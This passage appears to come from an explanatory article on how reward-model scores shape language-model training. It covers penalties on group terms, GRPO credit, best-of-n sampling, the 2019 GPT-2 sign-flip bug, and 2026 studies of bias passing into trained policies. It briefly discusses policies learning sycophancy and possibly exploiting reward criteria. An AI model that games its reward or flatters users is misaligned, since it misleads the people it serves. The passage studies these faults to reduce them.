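The argument is much weaker for group terms, because a policy is quite likely to write text that contains them. Suppose a user asks who worked in New York's early garment factories, and the policy is equally likely to give two good answers, one that mentions Jewish and Italian immigrants and one that says only "immigrants". If the reward model scores the first answer 0.5 points lower because it names the groups, training at β = 1 reduces that answer's probability from 50% to 38%. A penalty of 2 points reduces it to 12%.

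These penalties are invented, but they illustrate how a small difference between likely answers can matter more than an enormous one between unlikely answers. The result would also be hard to notice because the vaguer answer is fluent and inoffensive. Christian and colleagues call this kind of loss "linguistic erasure".

Whether a word's low score affects a language model trained on such scores depends on whether the word also lowers the score of a sentence that contains it. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it does. Reward models in that study scored tokens found only in dialect text higher than tokens found only in standard American English, by 0.55 on average. With full texts, every reward model preferred dialect on some topics and standard English on others. The size of the gap means little because the models' scales differ, but the result shows that one-token scores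 can be a poor guide to scores for whole answers.

Tests on full answers give better evidence for such penalties. In some of these tests, a reward model's choice changed with the race or gender in the opening sentence.

The preference for common words could affect ordinary text too. Suppose part of the score equals a · log f, where f is a word's frequency. The formula for the trained policy then multiplies the word's probability by

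exp( β · a · log f ) = f^(βa).

The starting model already gives common words a higher probability than rare ones, and the reward would widen that gap. If βa were 0.1, the probability of a word 100 times rarer than another would fall by a further factor of about 1.6 relative to the other word. Christian and colleagues suggest that the reward's preference for common words may contribute to the generic style of many chatbots, but they say that how it interacts with the drift penalty needs more study.

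### How GRPO and best-of-n use low scores

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, makes direct use of below-average scores. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and each answer i receives the credit

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − average score of the group ) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with positive credit more likely and answers with negative credit less likely. The table shows two groups of four answers that differ only in the score of answer D.

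| Answer | Score in group 1 | Credit in group 1 | Score in group 2 | Credit in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.34 | 2 | 0.80 |
| B | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.57 |
| C | 0 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.34 |
| D | −1 | −1.34 | −9 | −1.71 |

Lowering D's score from −1 to −9 only slightly increases the push against D. In a group of n answers, an answer's credit cannot fall below −√(n − 1), which is −1.73 for four answers, so a score of −900 would have almost the same effect as −9.

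The credit for the other answers changes more. Training goes from discouraging C to encouraging it, and the difference in credit between A and B shrinks from 0.89 to 0.23. A very low score can therefore make training less sensitive to differences among the better answers.

Best-of-n sampling is simpler. A language model writes n answers, and the developer keeps only the one with the highest score, either to show to a user or to use as an example for further training. The developer discards D in both groups, no matter how far its score is below the highest.

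A penalty can still matter in best-of-n if it keeps a good answer from ranking first. Suppose answer A would score 3.5, but the reward model deducts 1.5 points because the answer names a group. A then scores 2 and still beats answer B. If the deduction were 3 points, A would score 0.5 and B would win, even though neither score is near the bottom of the scale.

### The sign error of 2019

An accident at OpenAI in 2019 shows what can happen when a language model is trained to get low scores instead of high ones. Ziegler and colleagues were fine-tuning the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a particular style. The model read 32 to 64 tokens and wrote another 24. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, and the researchers trained a reward model on about 5,000 of these choices.

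The policy's training then maximised

R = r − λ · log( π / π_base ),

where r is the reward model's score and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from ordinary text. A bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The policy learned to write sexually explicit text, which the researchers had told labellers to mark down.

Flipping the sign of all of R would have rewarded drift as well as low scores, and should have produced gibberish. The text stayed fluent, so the second flip apparently restored the penalty on drift and left only r reversed. This is equivalent to making β negative in the formula for the trained policy.

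This explains why the OpenAI policy did not produce junk like the strings that gradient-guided search found for R-Gem-2B. The search only minimized the score, whereas the policy's text also had to be something GPT-2 might plausibly write. The starting probabilities offer some protection even when the reward has the wrong sign. If the odds of a slur against "LOVE" started at one to a billion, reversed training with R-Gem-2B's scores at β = 1 would raise them only to about one to 700.

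The accident therefore shows better than the token lists what kind of harmful text can score low. But it was a single run with an old, small model. The explicit text scored lowest because of that project's instructions, and another reward model's lowest-scoring fluent text might be quite different.

### Evidence that bias reaches trained policies

In March 2025, *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* argued, without testing it, that unfairness in a reward model might pass into the final language model. Two studies from 2026 tested this by training policies.

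In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race (Black or white) or gender (female or male). They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts from conversations that did not mention people. They then trained it for 1,000 steps with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, using only pairs for which the person's race or gender should not affect the answer.

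Standard GRPO improved the rewards but made the policy treat the groups less equally. Compared with four modified training methods, it ended with the largest gap on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. It also had the lowest accuracy on questions where the groups should receive equal treatment. Language models acting as judges gave its open-ended answers the lowest marks on all four criteria: consistent advice, equal assumptions about people's abilities, consistent tone, and no unnecessary comments about race or gender.

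GRPO compares an answer only with others to the same prompt, so a bonus shared by all of them cancels out, but a preference among them still affects training. If a reward model favours a warm tone when the prompt names one group and a plain list when it names another, the policy learns to treat the groups differently. Demir and colleagues found that their reward model scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person. The difference was larger for answers the policy had written for such a prompt.

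They also swapped the answers to the two prompts in each pair, changing words such as "she" to "he" where necessary. Before GRPO, the swapped answers scored almost the same as the originals. After standard GRPO, the reward model gave higher scores to the answers written for the group in the prompt, which suggests that the policy had adapted to the reward model's preferences.

Some of the bias might have appeared with any reward model, because the starting policy was not very helpful and more detailed answers leave more room for differences between groups. The experiment did not include an unbiased reward model for comparison. But the four modified methods had smaller DiscrimEval gaps while reaching similar rewards on separate test prompts, so greater helpfulness cannot explain all of the increase in bias. All four methods slowed the growth of bias without preventing it. The best one compares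 the answers for the two groups under the same prompt and adjusts training to bring their average scores together.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, isolated the effect of the preference labels. Their policies recommended one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers varied only the person's name and pronouns. They then biased the preference data by reversing, with probability q, each label that favoured the recommendation that went against the stereotype.

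The researchers trained reward models on labels with different values of q. For every prompt, they took the answer from a fixed set that each reward model scored highest, then fine-tuned a policy on those answers. A policy that ignored gender would match the stereotype 50% of the time. With ordinary neural reward models, policies built from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B matched it substantially more often as q increased. Results for Gemma and Qwen were similar. The bias also spread to film recommendations, although the policies had been fine-tuned only on jobs.

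This is stronger evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers controlled how much bias entered the labels. It also shows that a policy can learn a bias from the winning answers alone, without the losing answers or their scores. But the bias was artificial, so the experiment does not measure how much bias ordinary preference data would pass on.

Neither study began with a word that a reward model scores low. The closest evidence about individual words concerns ones that people like. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identified words that models trained on human feedback use much more than models without that training. Evaluators preferred texts with more of these words. Training on human feedback might also lead a model to avoid words people dislike, but a missing word is harder to notice than an overused one.

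Christian and colleagues (2025) say it is unclear how the behaviour they found interacts with the pretrained model and the drift penalty during training. They also leave open how differences between reward models might bias the policies trained with them.

A direct test would change only the low scores. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a suitable design for faults such as unnecessary length, unsupported confidence and flattery. It trains two copies of a policy from the same starting point, with the same prompts, penalty and schedule, and changes only the final layer of the reward model. To study group terms, researchers could edit that layer so that naming certain groups no longer lowers the score, then count how often each policy names those groups in answers where they are relevant.

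### General remedies

Averaging the scores of several reward models should reduce errors that only one of them makes, and would dilute peculiarities such as R-Lla-3B's list of code. Developers would first need to put the scores on a common scale, or the models whose scores vary most would dominate the average.

Averaging does not remove errors that the models share, such as those in Google's T5 ensembles. Combining the ten public models' rankings would still leave "Black people" near the bottom of the EloEverything items. Averaging the weights of several reward models has similar limits. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that existing weight-averaging methods did not fully remove an unwanted preference for a keyword without making answers worse.

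Another remedy is adversarial training, which means finding answers that a reward model scores wrongly and adding them to its training data with the right labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested a similar method. It added features that reward models tend to overvalue, such as unnecessary length, to answers and created training pairs in which the altered answer lost. These features had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. Retraining reduced the average mismatch between the models' preferences and people's by a modest 6.9%.

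Training a reward model on the code strings that gradient-guided search finds would teach it little, since they are bad answers and already score near the bottom. It would be more useful to find good answers that score too low, including ones that need to name a group, and add training pairs in which they are preferred.

Gaebler and colleagues instead limit what a reward model can learn. They turned Anthropic's published principles for its chatbot Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model judges an answer on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the results. One criterion measures whether an answer treats comparable people differently, but not which group benefits, so the reward model has no direct way to learn a preference for stereotypes. When the researchers repeated the job experiment with these rewards, the share of stereotyped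 recommendations changed little as they added more bias to the labels.

Developers can also inspect and change the weights. The reward model fitted to Gemma's judgements gave a positive weight to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), although the principles discourage it. When the researchers penalised sycophancy instead, the trained policies became much less sensitive to whether a user claimed to like a text. However, developers cannot directly control behaviour that the criteria leave out. The researchers also trained on answers from a fixed set, so they did not test whether a policy could learn to exploit the criteria during reinforcement learning.

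The remaining proposal is to ask labellers which answer is worse. With only two answers, this helps only if the question changes people's choices, but with four it adds information even if people judge the answers the same way. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers picked the best of four, which settles three of the six possible pairs and leaves the other three answers unordered. Picking the worst as well settles five of the six.

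*BiasGRPO* (2026) uses this kind of labeling, called best–worst scaling, to build a small reward model for social bias. On 1,000 texts, the model's scores agreed more closely with an automatic measure of attacks on people's identity than the scores of the other bias detectors tested. Two of the others had rank correlations of 0.09 and −0.14 with that measure. But the detectors differed in more than their labels, so the comparison does not show how much asking for the worst item helped.
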